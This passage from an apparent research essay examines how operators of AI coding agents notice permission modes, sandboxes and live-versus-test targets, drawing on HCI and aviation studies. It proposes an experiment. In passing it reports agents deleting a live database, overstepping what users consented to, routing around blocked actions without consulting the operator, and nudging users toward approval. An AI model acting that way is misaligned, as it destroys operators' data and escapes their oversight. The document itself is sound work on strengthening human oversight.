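| Target | Live customer database, "orders" table | That this isn't the test copy |
| Reach | Deletes 41,000 rows | That the agent's idea of "old" is much broader than theirs |
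| Reversibility | No undo, last backup nine hours ago | What a wrong yes would cost |
| Sandbox | Runs outside the sandbox | That the sandbox won't limit the damage |

Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts show whether the operator can recover from an action. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, 31% were easy to reverse and 40% caused at least some permanent loss.

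The software that enforces the permissions should supply the details in an approval prompt, and show "unknown" for any it can't determine, such as what a script will delete. The agent shouldn't write them, because it can be wrong about its target, as the PocketOS agent apparently was. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent might subtly nudge users towards approval.

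A prompt should also state how long an approval lasts. Clicking "Don't ask again" can put the session in a different mode, because it changes what the agent can do later without asking. In the Codex example, the prompt offered to stop asking about the editing command, although the user only wanted to change one word. Wang and colleagues point out that such choices keep widening an agent's permissions and nothing systematically narrows them again.

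None of these studies tested a prompt with all four details. Clear wording also has limits. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amount or the recipient, yet those who decided every time approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions.

Operators can approve or reject some actions after the agent has taken them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed a list of them and accepted or rejected them. It prompts the user before sensitive, irreversible access, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary set-up, with the same 99% success rate. It covers only files, so it can't hold back a deletion on a remote database.

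### What operators lose when a model answers the prompts

Anthropic's evidence suggests that an automatic reviewer stops far more dangerous commands than a typical person clicking through prompts. But Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, because the earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, as the operator would have known. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

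Operators also lose reminders of the agent's current state. Suppose an operator mistakes the live window for the test copy. In Manual mode, the agent's first database command, perhaps a harmless query that counts the old records, would normally produce a prompt. If the prompt shows the live address, the operator can discover the mistake before the agent deletes anything. In auto mode, the classifier would probably let the query run without a prompt. It might then block the deletion, but if it misclassified the database as a test copy, the operator would have no chance to correct the error before the deletion ran.

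Blocked actions give the operator few reminders because they are rare. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another approach without waiting for the operator.

None of these experiments measured whether prompts help people remember where an agent is running, and a prompt that the operator doesn't read can't help much. But even an unread prompt shows that the agent still asks for approval for some actions. When no prompts appear, the operator can't tell whether anything is checking the agent's actions.

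A product could restore part of this signal by keeping one approval prompt, shown the first time in a session that the agent connects to a live system. The operator would see it only once per session, so they would have little chance to start approving it out of habit during that session, and it would appear before the agent deleted anything on a live system. Someone would have to label the live systems correctly beforehand so that the software could recognize them.

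## Standing labels, colours, sounds and touch

A standing signal lasts as long as the state it indicates, whereas an approval prompt disappears once the operator answers it. An operator who comes back from lunch can therefore still see, hear or feel the signal. It prevents an error only if it is accurate and the operator notices and understands it. Experiments with text editors and aircraft suggest that people often miss even accurate signals.

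### What current signals report

Claude Code's status bar shows a symbol followed by the name of the permission mode. Manual and plan mode have a pause symbol, and the other four modes have a fast-forward symbol. Those four include "don't ask on", which blocks any action that would need approval, and "bypass permissions on", which allows almost everything. An operator who looks only at the symbol could confuse these two modes.

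The words in the status bar also matter when the operator changes mode. Anthropic explains that Shift+Tab steps through the modes in a fixed order, with optional modes after plan mode. If auto is the only optional mode, one press takes the session from plan to auto. If bypass-permissions is also available, the first press selects bypass-permissions and the second selects auto. Someone who learned the sequence on one machine can press once on another and turn off most checks when they meant to hand them to the classifier, and they can see the mistake only in the status bar.

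Snowflake, a data company, marks the approval modes of its coding agent CoCo with icons. The default mode, which asks about new or risky actions, has a shield. Auto mode, which asks less often, has a shield with a check mark, which some operators may mistake for a sign of extra protection. The bypass mode has a warning icon. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the icon shows a setting for the whole machine, so changing the mode in one chat changes it in every chat in every project. An operator who selects bypass for a disposable project also turns it on for any chat that works on live data, even in a window they may not be looking at.

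Craft Agents, another agent program, keeps a separate mode for each session. It shows a green indicator when the agent can only read, amber when it asks before changing anything, and violet when it runs everything automatically. OpenAgent, a terminal agent, turns its whole interface red when it stops asking for approval. OpenAgent's *Permission modes* recommends that setting for sandboxed virtual machines and throwaway folders. Operators who follow this advice will see the red interface mostly when mistakes would do little damage, and may learn to ignore it.

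Engineers also use colour to mark the environments where agents work. Many companies set the terminal prompt to red on live servers, and GitLab changed its own prompts after an engineer emptied the wrong database server in 2017. In Amazon's cloud console, users who switch to a role in another account can pick a colour for it, which appears at the top of the page. Because each user picks the colour, two colleagues may see different colours for the same live account.

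| Signal | What it reports | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's status-bar text | Permission mode | Sandbox and credentials |
| CoCo's icon | Approval mode for the whole machine | Whether the optional terminal sandbox is on |
| Craft Agents' coloured indicator | Permission mode for one session | Which systems the agent's credentials open |
| OpenAgent's red interface | That the agent no longer asks | Whether the machine is disposable |
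| Coloured terminal prompt | The server the terminal is connected to | Other systems that a command can reach |
| Role colour in Amazon's console | The account and role open in the browser | The credential that an agent is using elsewhere |

The four agent products show how often the agent asks for permission, while the terminal and the console show a location. None of the six would have revealed the stray token that let an agent working on a staging task delete PocketOS's live database.

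### Sounds that follow the user's actions

Unlike a coloured label, a sound reaches people wherever they are looking. In a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Monk, each keystroke made a sound that depended on the current mode. Sellen and colleagues report that this cut mode errors by a third. In *The design and evaluation of a sonically-enhanced tool palette*, Brewster and Clarke used short sounds to indicate which drawing tool was active and when it changed, and people did significantly fewer tasks with the wrong tool.

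Sellen and colleagues call Monk's sounds reactive because the user hears one only after pressing a key. In an editor where a single key can delete text, the sound may come too late. An agent's operator usually types a whole sentence before pressing Enter, so if each keystroke in the live window made a distinctive sound, the operator would hear it before the agent received anything. The sound would not help with an approval prompt that accepts a single key.

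A continuous tone would warn the operator before the first keystroke, but few people would tolerate one all day. Keystroke sounds don't play during most of an agent's work, because the operator isn't typing then.

### A pedal that the user has to hold down

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton compared a visual signal with one that people felt in their muscles. They tested 12 experienced users of the text editor vi and 12 people who had never used it. Each person moved through a text of about 190 words and inserted "errorerror" after each of the 75 words printed in capitals. Every few seconds a second computer beeped, and the person had to turn to it and click a number before returning to the text.

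The editor had one mode for moving around and another for inserting text. Everyone worked in four conditions. They changed mode either with keys or with a foot pedal, which they held down to insert text and released to move around. In half the conditions, the entire screen also turned dark pink during insertion.

Both signals reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. It accounted for 11.0% to 15.6% of the variation in errors, depending on how the researchers counted them, compared with 4.1% to 4.8% for the pink screen. The pedal also shortened the delay before people resumed editing after an interruption, while the pink screen had no effect on it. The researchers took this delay as a sign of how long people needed to work out which mode they were in.

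The comparison depends on the signals they chose, and they concede that a flashing screen might have worked better than a pink one. But an entirely pink screen is already a stronger signal than a word in a status bar.

To check whether the pedal worked only because it left the hands free, the researchers gave 15 other vi experts a latching pedal, which switched mode with one press and back with another. People still used their feet but didn't have to keep pressing. The held pedal led to significantly fewer errors than either the latching pedal or the keys. The latching pedal was no better than the keys once the researchers excluded harmless extra presses of Escape.

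A mode that the user holds on with a foot is harder to forget because they have to keep pressing. They feel the pressure in their leg for as long as the mode lasts, and can notice it without looking away from the text. If their attention slips and the foot comes up, the mode ends. With a latch, the user may have switched the mode on an hour ago, and has to remember doing so or look for a label.

An operator cannot hold down a pedal while an agent works for six hours, but could use a held control to give it brief access to a live database. Sellen and colleagues recommend held controls for short interruptions to a main task, such as pressing Shift for one capital letter, and expect more errors from a latch such as Caps Lock. The agent would work on the test copy by default and could use the live password only while the operator held down a key. Releasing the key would stop the agent from starting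 further commands on the live database. The agent also could not move to the live system by itself, provided it had no other copy of the password.

For longer jobs, the nearest equivalent is permission that expires after, say, ten minutes unless the operator renews it. The agent still returns to the safer state automatically, but the operator loses the muscular reminder, so the evidence for the pedal only partly supports this design. "Don't ask again" is a latch, so it stays on after the operator has forgotten clicking it.

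### Where pilots look when a mode changes

An airliner's mode labels are short pieces of text, much like the one in an agent's status bar. Randall Mumaw of Boeing, Nadine Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens tested how pilots use these labels (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines each flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a device tracked their eyes. Three times during each flight, the experimenters replaced a correct mode label with one that made no sense at that moment.

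Sarter (2024) reports the results in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US aviation regulator. The pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the mode labels. Each time a false label appeared, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong. In another study she reviews, pilots spent 4.7% of their time looking at the labels. She also reports a study in which pilots never visually checked 40% of mode changes. Pilots who did check a change usually looked within 10 seconds, and those who hadn't looked within 20 seconds tended to miss it.

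The false labels didn't change how the aircraft flew. Pilots who were watching the altitude and speed had no other sign of a problem, so this part of the test may make them look more careless than they were. Another event in the same flights did have consequences. After a change to the cruising altitude, the autopilot entered a mode in which it would not begin the descent by itself. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that 4 of the 20 pilots corrected this in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the label but done nothing. They may not have taken it in, or may not have known what the mode would do.

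Pilots can partly make up for an unread label by watching the aircraft, because a wrong mode soon shows up as a wrong speed or height. Watching an agent helps less, because until it tries to delete the live database, its output is the same whether or not it is able to.

### Touch and peripheral vision

If people rarely look at a label, a signal can reach them by touch or at the edge of their vision. Sklar and Sarter tested touch in 1999 with 21 flight instructors in a simulator, where the autopilot sometimes changed mode without a command. A third had only the usual visual labels, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that the group with labels alone noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one type of event, people with the vibration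 responded in about two seconds instead of five. They sometimes missed a vibration while they were using that arm to work the controls.

Nikolic and Sarter (2001, *Peripheral visual feedback*) tested two displays that pilots could notice without looking straight at them. One was a more conspicuous version of the usual mode label, and the other was a coloured strip along the bottom of both monitors. Both helped pilots notice more changes and respond faster, without disrupting their other visual tasks more than the existing labels did.

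Sarter explains in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that peripheral displays and vibrations have different strengths. Pilots with the peripheral displays still missed a considerable number of changes, while those with vibrations missed almost none, even when they were busiest. But pilots identified the kind of change more accurately from the displays' colour, misidentifying 1 of 576 changes, compared with 7 of 168 from vibrations on the inner or outer side of the wrist. Each signal had to distinguish only two kinds of change.

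Touch seems best suited to alerting an agent's operator to a change. A watch could vibrate when a session gains access to a live system or stops asking for approval. The operator would then read the details on the screen, because a vibration can't convey which database is involved. A strip along the edge of the window could keep showing the new state after the vibration stops. If the watch vibrated for every minor change, operators would probably learn to ignore it, as they do with frequent prompts.

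### Browser padlocks that people ignored or misread

For years, web browsers displayed a padlock as a standing signal that the connection to a website was encrypted. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks and removed the signs of a secure connection. None of them withheld a password. The researchers then removed a picture that each customer had chosen and was supposed to check before logging in. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 still typed their passwords.

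Many people who did see the padlock misunderstood it. Google's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research knew precisely what the padlock meant. Many took it as a sign that the website was trustworthy, although nearly all fraudulent sites that imitate real ones also encrypt their connections. Google replaced the padlock in its Chrome browser with a neutral settings icon.

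An operator may not notice that a "sandboxed" label is missing, or may read "sandboxed" as "harmless" when the agent's file tools run outside the sandbox. A product can reduce the first problem by conspicuously displaying "not sandboxed" when the agent runs without a sandbox. The second problem needs more specific wording, such as "shell commands sandboxed, file tools not".

### How far to trust a "sandboxed" label

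Suppose 95% of a company's agent sessions run in a sandbox. The label "sandboxed" appears in 99% of those sessions, but also in 20% of the unconfined ones. These rates give the following counts for 10,000 sessions.

| | Label shown | Label not shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | 9,405 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Unconfined | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 9,505 | 495 | 10,000 |

Of 9,505 sessions with the label, 100 are unconfined, or about 1.05%. Before the operator looks at the label, the chance that a session is unconfined is 5%, so seeing the label reduces it to about a fifth of that. An operator who opens 20 labelled sessions a week will still meet a falsely labelled one about every five weeks.

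The figure depends heavily on what share of sessions are sandboxed. In a company where only half are, the same label would appear in 4,950 sandboxed sessions and 1,000 unconfined ones. Nearly 17% of the labelled sessions would be unconfined, even though the labelling software had not changed.

A false label does extra harm because operators take less care when they trust it. In the earlier invented example, operators carefully read 80% of prompts when they think an agent is unconfined and 30% when they think it is sandboxed. Suppose the agent also proposes one harmful command in each of the 500 unconfined sessions, and operators always catch it when they read the prompt carefully.

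| Situation | Harmful commands approved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No label, operators assume every session is sandboxed | 350 |
| Label present, but operators don't notice when it is missing | 350 |
| Label present, and operators notice when it is missing | 150 |
| No label, operators treat every session as unconfined | 100 |

An imperfect label therefore helps people who would otherwise assume they were safe, and slightly harms people who would otherwise be cautious. To stay safe, those cautious people also have to read most of the prompts in 9,500 sandboxed sessions. The label is useless if operators overlook its absence, as the bank customers did.

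### Labels from settings and labels from tests

Most labels display a stored configuration value. This is quick and cheap, but the value can differ from what the software enforces.

A product could instead test the sandbox by running a small program the same way it runs the agent's commands. The program would try to create a file outside the project folder and contact an address that the sandbox should block. If either attempt succeeded, the label would change to "not sandboxed". If the test couldn't run, the label would read "unknown".

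Suppose the test reduces false labels from 20% of unconfined sessions to 2%, with everything else unchanged. Only 10 of the 500 unconfined sessions would carry the label, and about 0.1% of labelled sessions would be unconfined. With the reading rates above, operators who noticed a missing label would approve 105 harmful commands instead of 150. The 2% is invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real figure for any agent product.

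Claude Code already has a manual test of this kind for a different component. A status page can show that Anthropic's server is set to review actions in auto mode. An operator can find out which model the local classifier actually used by following Anthropic's advice to have the agent run a harmless network command and then search a log for the request to the classifier.

A live test has weaknesses of its own:

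- A blocked connection may only mean that the office network is down. The test should also contact an address that the sandbox permits, to make sure that the network works.
- The test covers only the routes it tries, so it would have to include the agent's file tools and connected services as well as shell commands.
- The result goes out of date. The product would need to repeat the test when the operator resumes a session, changes a setting or approves an exception, and show when it last ran.
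- Some actions are too dangerous to try. Nobody should test whether an agent can delete the live database by deleting something from it, but the product can ask the database server which rights the password carries.

When the two sources disagree, it is probably best to show both, for example "Sandbox set to on, but test write succeeded". The operator can then see that something is broken, whereas "not sandboxed" alone might look like a setting someone chose.

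### The options ranked

The list below ranks six signals by experimental support, strongest first. The order is a judgement, because no study has compared all six and none of the experiments involved an AI agent.

| Rank | Signal | Evidence | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control that the user holds down | Two editing experiments, with 24 and 15 people. Fewer errors than with keys or a latching pedal | Forgetting a temporary mode |
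| 2 | Vibration when a mode changes | Simulator experiment with 21 flight instructors. Nearly all changes noticed, against 83% with labels alone | Missing an unannounced change |
| 3 | Strip or larger label in peripheral vision | Simulator experiment. More changes noticed than with ordinary labels, but fewer than with vibration | Missing an unannounced change |
| 4 | Sound that depends on the mode or tool | A third fewer mode errors in Monk's experiment, and fewer tasks done with the wrong tool in Brewster and Clarke's | Acting in the wrong mode while looking elsewhere |
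| 5 | Colour across the whole screen | Fewer errors in Sellen and colleagues' first experiment, but a smaller effect than the pedal | Forgetting which mode or window is active |
| 6 | Small text label or icon | Pilots seldom looked at mode labels and often missed what they meant | Uncertainty, when the operator stops to check |

The order of ranks 2 to 5 is the least certain because the experiments measured different things. Sklar and Sarter counted how many changes people noticed, while Monk counted errors. The small label comes last because people overlook it, but products still need one because it is the only signal on the list that can name a database or explain that a sandbox covers only shell commands. The other signals can make the operator look at the label.

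None of these signals helps if its designer shares the operator's false belief, as could easily have happened with the PocketOS token.

### Colour blindness

About 1 man in 12 and 1 woman in 200 have some form of red-green colour blindness. They may have trouble telling Craft Agents' green indicator (the agent can only read) from its amber one (the agent can edit after approval). Red also looks dark to some of them, so a red border on a black terminal may be hard to see.

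Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to combine colour with differences in shape and pattern, and to spread signals across senses. An agent's live session could have a thick striped border with the word "LIVE", and a test session could have a thin plain border. A designer can check whether the two still look different in a black-and-white screenshot. Blind operators who use a screen reader need the same information as text, ideally read aloud when it changes.

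### Several agents on one screen

An operator who supervises six agents has six sets of signals to follow, so colour works best if it marks the exceptions. If five of the six windows are red because their agents never ask for permission, red no longer helps the operator find the one connected to the live database.

A colour should also have one meaning across the screen. If one product uses red for "never asks" and the terminal beside it uses red for "live server", an operator can't tell at a glance what a red window means. Using the border colour only to show what the agent could damage, and text to show the permission mode, would avoid this.

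Moving text makes peripheral signals harder to notice. In a follow-up to the cockpit experiments, pilots noticed significantly fewer signals when they appeared among moving objects of a similar colour. Agents fill their windows with scrolling output, and many show deleted lines in red and added lines in green. A red or green strip beside that output may be easy to miss, so a colour that appears nowhere else on the screen would be safer.

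Giving six agents six different tones would also be hard to follow, because people identify fewer sounds correctly when several play at once. A single sound for any session that gains access to a live system, followed by a visual marker on that session's window, would be easier to learn.

### Unattended runs

When an agent runs overnight with nobody watching, a standing signal such as a red border can help only before the operator leaves and after they return.

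Before leaving, the operator needs to know the current state and what could change it overnight. "Sandbox on, retries outside allowed, live password present" is more useful than "auto mode on". After returning, they need to know what changed while they were away, which a label for the current state can't show. Craft Agents already stores some of this for each session, including the previous mode, the time of the last change, and whether the user, the system or a session restore caused it. A product could show this as "Execute since 02:14, changed by the system".

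A phone or watch could alert the operator in the meantime. But the flight instructors who noticed nearly every vibration were awake, in their seats and expecting to deal with changes, so the experiment is weak evidence that someone asleep or driving would notice an alert. An agent can also delete a database in seconds, which may not give the operator time to respond.

The software therefore has to stay within safe limits without the operator. Snowflake recommends running overnight automations in its default mode, where the agent stalls if it reaches an action that needs approval. To avoid stalls, the operator can run a new automation once during the day and approve the tools it needs, so that later runs proceed without further approval. Like the latching pedal, that approval stays in force until someone remembers to remove it, so the operator should check during the trial run that the approved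 tools can't reach anything they aren't prepared to lose.

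## How to test whether a signal prevents errors

A signal prevents an error only if the operator notices the agent's state, understands what that state permits, predicts what could change it, and acts differently as a result. A test has to measure all four, because a signal can succeed at one and fail at the next. For example, an operator may see the word "live" and know what it means, but leave the agent unattended because they wrongly expect it to ask before it deletes anything.

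### Why "did you see the label?" is not enough

Asking participants whether they saw the label suggests to them that it mattered, so some will say yes because they assume they must have seen it. Others looked at it but took nothing in, like the airline pilots who looked at a false mode label and didn't notice it was wrong.

People also judge their own awareness badly. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews and found that self-ratings mostly don't match tests of what people know. One explanation it reports is that the ratings reflect confidence and workload.

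In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which a coding agent sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the visible checks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where people failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

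A questionnaire about confusion can also miss cases. In the simulator study *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, 31 people reported mode confusion with a five-mode cruise control, 19 with four modes and 2 with three. The differences are large, but anyone who was confused without realising it would have answered no.

Watching what people do doesn't always show what they believe. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) gives the example of a driver who texts while the car still needs supervision. The driver may think the car is in a more automated mode, or may know the mode and text anyway. Likewise, an operator who lets an agent delete live data may believe it is the test copy, or may know it is live and trust the backup. Plum and Shi know of no standard measure of mode awareness for driving, and recommend combining several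 measures.

### Pausing the task to ask questions

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed, tests knowledge directly. The researcher freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The answers are either right or wrong. For an agent, the questions could be:

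- Which database is the agent connected to?
- What would be lost if it emptied the orders table now?
- Will it ask you first?

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) used three such pauses to compare an augmented-reality display with a mobile one for people working with a robot.

SAGAT has the best evidence of the methods that Moens and colleagues reviewed. It detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM, a rival method that asks questions while the task continues, was 64%. These percentages may be too high, since researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), which compares the two methods, Endsley was evaluating her own technique, SAGAT.

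SAGAT's main weakness for testing agent signals is that the first question reveals what is being tested. A participant who has just had to name the database will probably keep checking it. Using only one pause avoids this but makes SAGAT less able to detect differences. Pauses are also hard to use outside a simulation, because real work can't simply be paused.

### Eye tracking and unannounced changes

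An eye tracker records where people look without interrupting them. It can distinguish an operator who never looked at the label from one who looked and misunderstood it, but it can't show what either believed. Moens and colleagues report that only four of ten studies comparing eye movements with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation.

General patterns of eye movement can be misleading. Across all participants in the coding study, those who fixed the hidden defect shifted their gaze less often than those who did not (147 fixations a minute against 167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the rate was higher in the task where they succeeded. A test of signals should therefore record whether people looked at the signal after it changed, rather than infer awareness from how often their gaze shifted.

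Researchers can also change the system's state without warning and watch how people respond. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, did this with 40 people in a driving simulator. The automation sometimes stopped in sharp bends, in fog or where road markings had worn away. One group had a basic visual display, and the other also had sounds, steering-wheel feedback and an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits. The fuller display improved people's knowledge of the automation but didn't necessarily improve their driving when the automation stopped, so a questionnaire alone would have overstated the display's benefit.

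*A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* examined 23 studies and found no tool that measured awareness, confusion and errors together. It suggests, for example, combining pauses with a record of what people do.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A signal could increase the number of dangerous actions operators stop just by making them stop more actions of every kind. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates this greater caution from a better ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones.

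The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous actions that people stop, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe actions they stop. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means people stop safe and dangerous actions at the same rate. The rates below are invented.

| Signal | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
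|---|---|---|---|
| Small text label | 15% | 2% | 1.02 |
| Alarming signal | 30% | 8% | 0.88 |
| Informative signal | 30% | 2% | 1.53 |

Both stronger signals double the hit rate, but only the informative one helps people tell the two kinds of action apart. The alarming signal might still be worth having where a missed deletion does far more harm than an interruption, but it would stop four times as much safe work as the label would, and operators might turn it off.

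In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the required ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. When a model handled some of the actions first, the rates were 53.9% and 3.1%, and d′ was about 2.0. The second arrangement blocked fewer actions of both kinds, but it was no worse at separating unrequested actions from required ones. Both d′ values are rough estimates from group averages, and the difference between them may be due to chance.

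### An experiment with three signals

The following experiment would compare a text label, a whole-window colour change and a prompt that names the target. Participants who already use coding agents would supervise an agent tidying a simulated customer database while they edit a document in another window.

The second task matters because people who have nothing to do but watch for a signal will notice it more often than they would at work. In *Adaptive automation*, drivers who had to change a CD found it hard to tell from a dashboard status bar whether the automation had taken control. *ParallelPilot* (2026), based on interviews with 14 developers who run several agents at once, similarly reports that turning away from a task even briefly often led them to miss an agent's updates.

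The researcher assigns each participant at random to one of three groups:

- **Label:** the status bar reads "Test copy" or "Live system".
- **Colour:** the same label appears, and the whole window also changes colour when the target is live.
- **Prompt:** the same label appears, and before each rebuild of a table the agent asks for approval in a prompt that names the database.

In the first two groups, the agent shows each planned command for 20 seconds before running it, and the participant can press "Stop". In the prompt group, rebuilds wait for an answer and other commands follow the 20-second rule. The session then runs as follows:

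1. Participants learn what the signals mean. They also learn that rebuilding a table empties it and refills it with sample data, which is routine in the test copy but would destroy customers' orders in the live system. A short quiz confirms that they understand.
2. The agent works on the test copy and rebuilds tables there every few minutes. All of these rebuilds are safe.
3. The target changes to the live system. Nothing announces this except the signal for that group.
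4. The agent runs two harmless queries on the live system, then plans to rebuild the orders table.
5. Once the participant stops or allows the rebuild, or the 20 seconds run out, the screen goes blank. The participant answers the SAGAT questions and explains what could have changed the target.

Stopping the last rebuild counts as a hit, while stopping an earlier rebuild or a query counts as a false alarm. The test includes queries to identify people who respond to the live signal by stopping everything.

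The researcher also records how long each participant takes to stop the last rebuild. Averaging these times would mislead, because the average leaves out people who never stop it. A signal that three people noticed instantly would look better than one that sixty people noticed after ten seconds. A better measure is the share of each group that had stopped the rebuild within 5, 10 and 20 seconds.

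Combining the measures shows where a signal failed:

| Looked at the signal | Named the live system | Knew what the rebuild would do | Stopped it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No | Didn't notice the signal |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Looked without taking it in |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Misunderstood what the state permits |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Knew, but didn't care or expected another safeguard |
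| No | No | Yes | Yes | Stopped it for another reason |

A better colour might help the people in the first row, but it would do nothing for those in the fourth.

Unlike the other signals, the prompt names the target database and makes the agent wait. If the prompt group does best, the experiment can't show which of these helped. A fourth group, with a prompt that doesn't name the database, would separate the two effects.

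### How many people it needs

Suppose 15% of the label group stop the dangerous rebuild, which is close to the rate Anthropic found for approval prompts, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 30% with another signal. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% significance level, which limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists, and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

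For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.15, p₂ is 0.30 and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.157 and 0.489. The square of their sum is about 2.71, and dividing by 0.15² gives just over 120, so each group needs 121 people, or 363 for three groups.

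That figure assumes a single comparison. Testing both the colour and the prompt against the label increases the chance of a false positive. Halving the significance level for each test corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 147 people per group, or 441 in all.

Even this experiment couldn't rank two good signals that perform similarly, because distinguishing a 30% hit rate from a 35% one would take nearly 1,400 people per group.

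### Rare changes and long sessions

Each participant should experience only one change of target, because people who experience many would soon learn to watch for them, whereas an operator at work may go weeks without one. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of such learning. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one with an obvious failure, people fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and an obvious failure didn't improve detection overall, but the results suggest that one event can briefly make people more attentive and distort the next measurement. Limiting each person to one change means the experiment needs hundreds of people, which makes it much more expensive than giving each person twenty changes.

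The session also has to be long enough for attention to fade. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, so a ten-minute trial could overstate how well a signal works after hours of work. In the proposed experiment, the change could come after 15 minutes for a randomly chosen half of each group and after 75 minutes for the other half. With 121 people per group, this would give only a rough idea of whether one signal loses its effect faster than another.

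### Participants who know that nothing is real

Participants who realise that nothing real is at stake can, like Anthropic's testers, reasonably let the agent empty the "live" database. Knowing that a researcher is watching may instead make participants more careful than usual.

Participants are less likely to take this extra care if they don't know the study's purpose. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, without telling them that an attacker had compromised the agent. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also hid its focus on manipulative web pages from people who were supervising an agent. In the proposed experiment, the researcher could let participants believe that the study is about how people divide their time between an agent and their own work, then explain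 the real purpose afterwards.

To give participants something to lose, the researcher could pay a bonus that depends on both the live data surviving and the amount of work finished. The bonus should be set so that participants would lose as much by stopping everything as by stopping nothing. At the end, the researcher should ask participants what they thought the study was about and report the results with and without those who guessed its purpose.

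The hit rates still don't reliably predict what happens at work. The differences between groups are more trustworthy, because random assignment spreads sceptical participants evenly across the groups. But these differences could also mislead if one signal works mainly by frightening people, because that signal would have less effect on participants who know that nothing is at stake.

### What researchers had tried with AI agents by late 2026

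Researchers have tried most parts of this experiment separately, but apparently no published trial compares signals of an agent's target or permission state. Companies may have run such trials privately.

| Part of the experiment | Closest trial with an AI agent | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous action among many ordinary ones | Anthropic, 1,053 testers | Didn't compare signals |
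| Both hits and false alarms | Yan, 113 people | Compared ways of giving approval |
| Hidden purpose | Li and colleagues, 303 people | Tested deception by a compromised agent |
| Gaze, actions and confidence together | Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people | The danger was a defect in the code |
| A status display for several agents | *ParallelPilot*, 16 developers | Showed whether agents were running, waiting or finished |

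Li and colleagues came closest to testing a signal, because they also studied security warnings. They found that warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check. A "live system" label might similarly reassure an operator that the software checks for mistakes, which is another reason to measure what people do as well as what they notice.

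### Measuring errors in everyday use

A laboratory test covers only part of an operator's job. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards. A company that introduces a new signal should therefore keep measuring errors in real work, ideally by giving the signal to randomly chosen teams first.

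The most direct measure is the number of wrong-target actions, in which an agent changes a system other than the one the operator intended. To count them, the software needs to record both the intended system, which the operator can choose when a session starts, and the actual one, which the address and credential in each command identify. Dividing the count by the number of sessions gives a rate, which Yan's collection of public incident reports could not provide.

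Such errors may be too rare to show quickly whether a signal works. If one session in 1,000 includes a wrong-target action and a new signal halves that rate, detecting the change would take about 47,000 sessions with the signal and as many without it. It would take more in practice, because sessions by the same operator tend to be similar.

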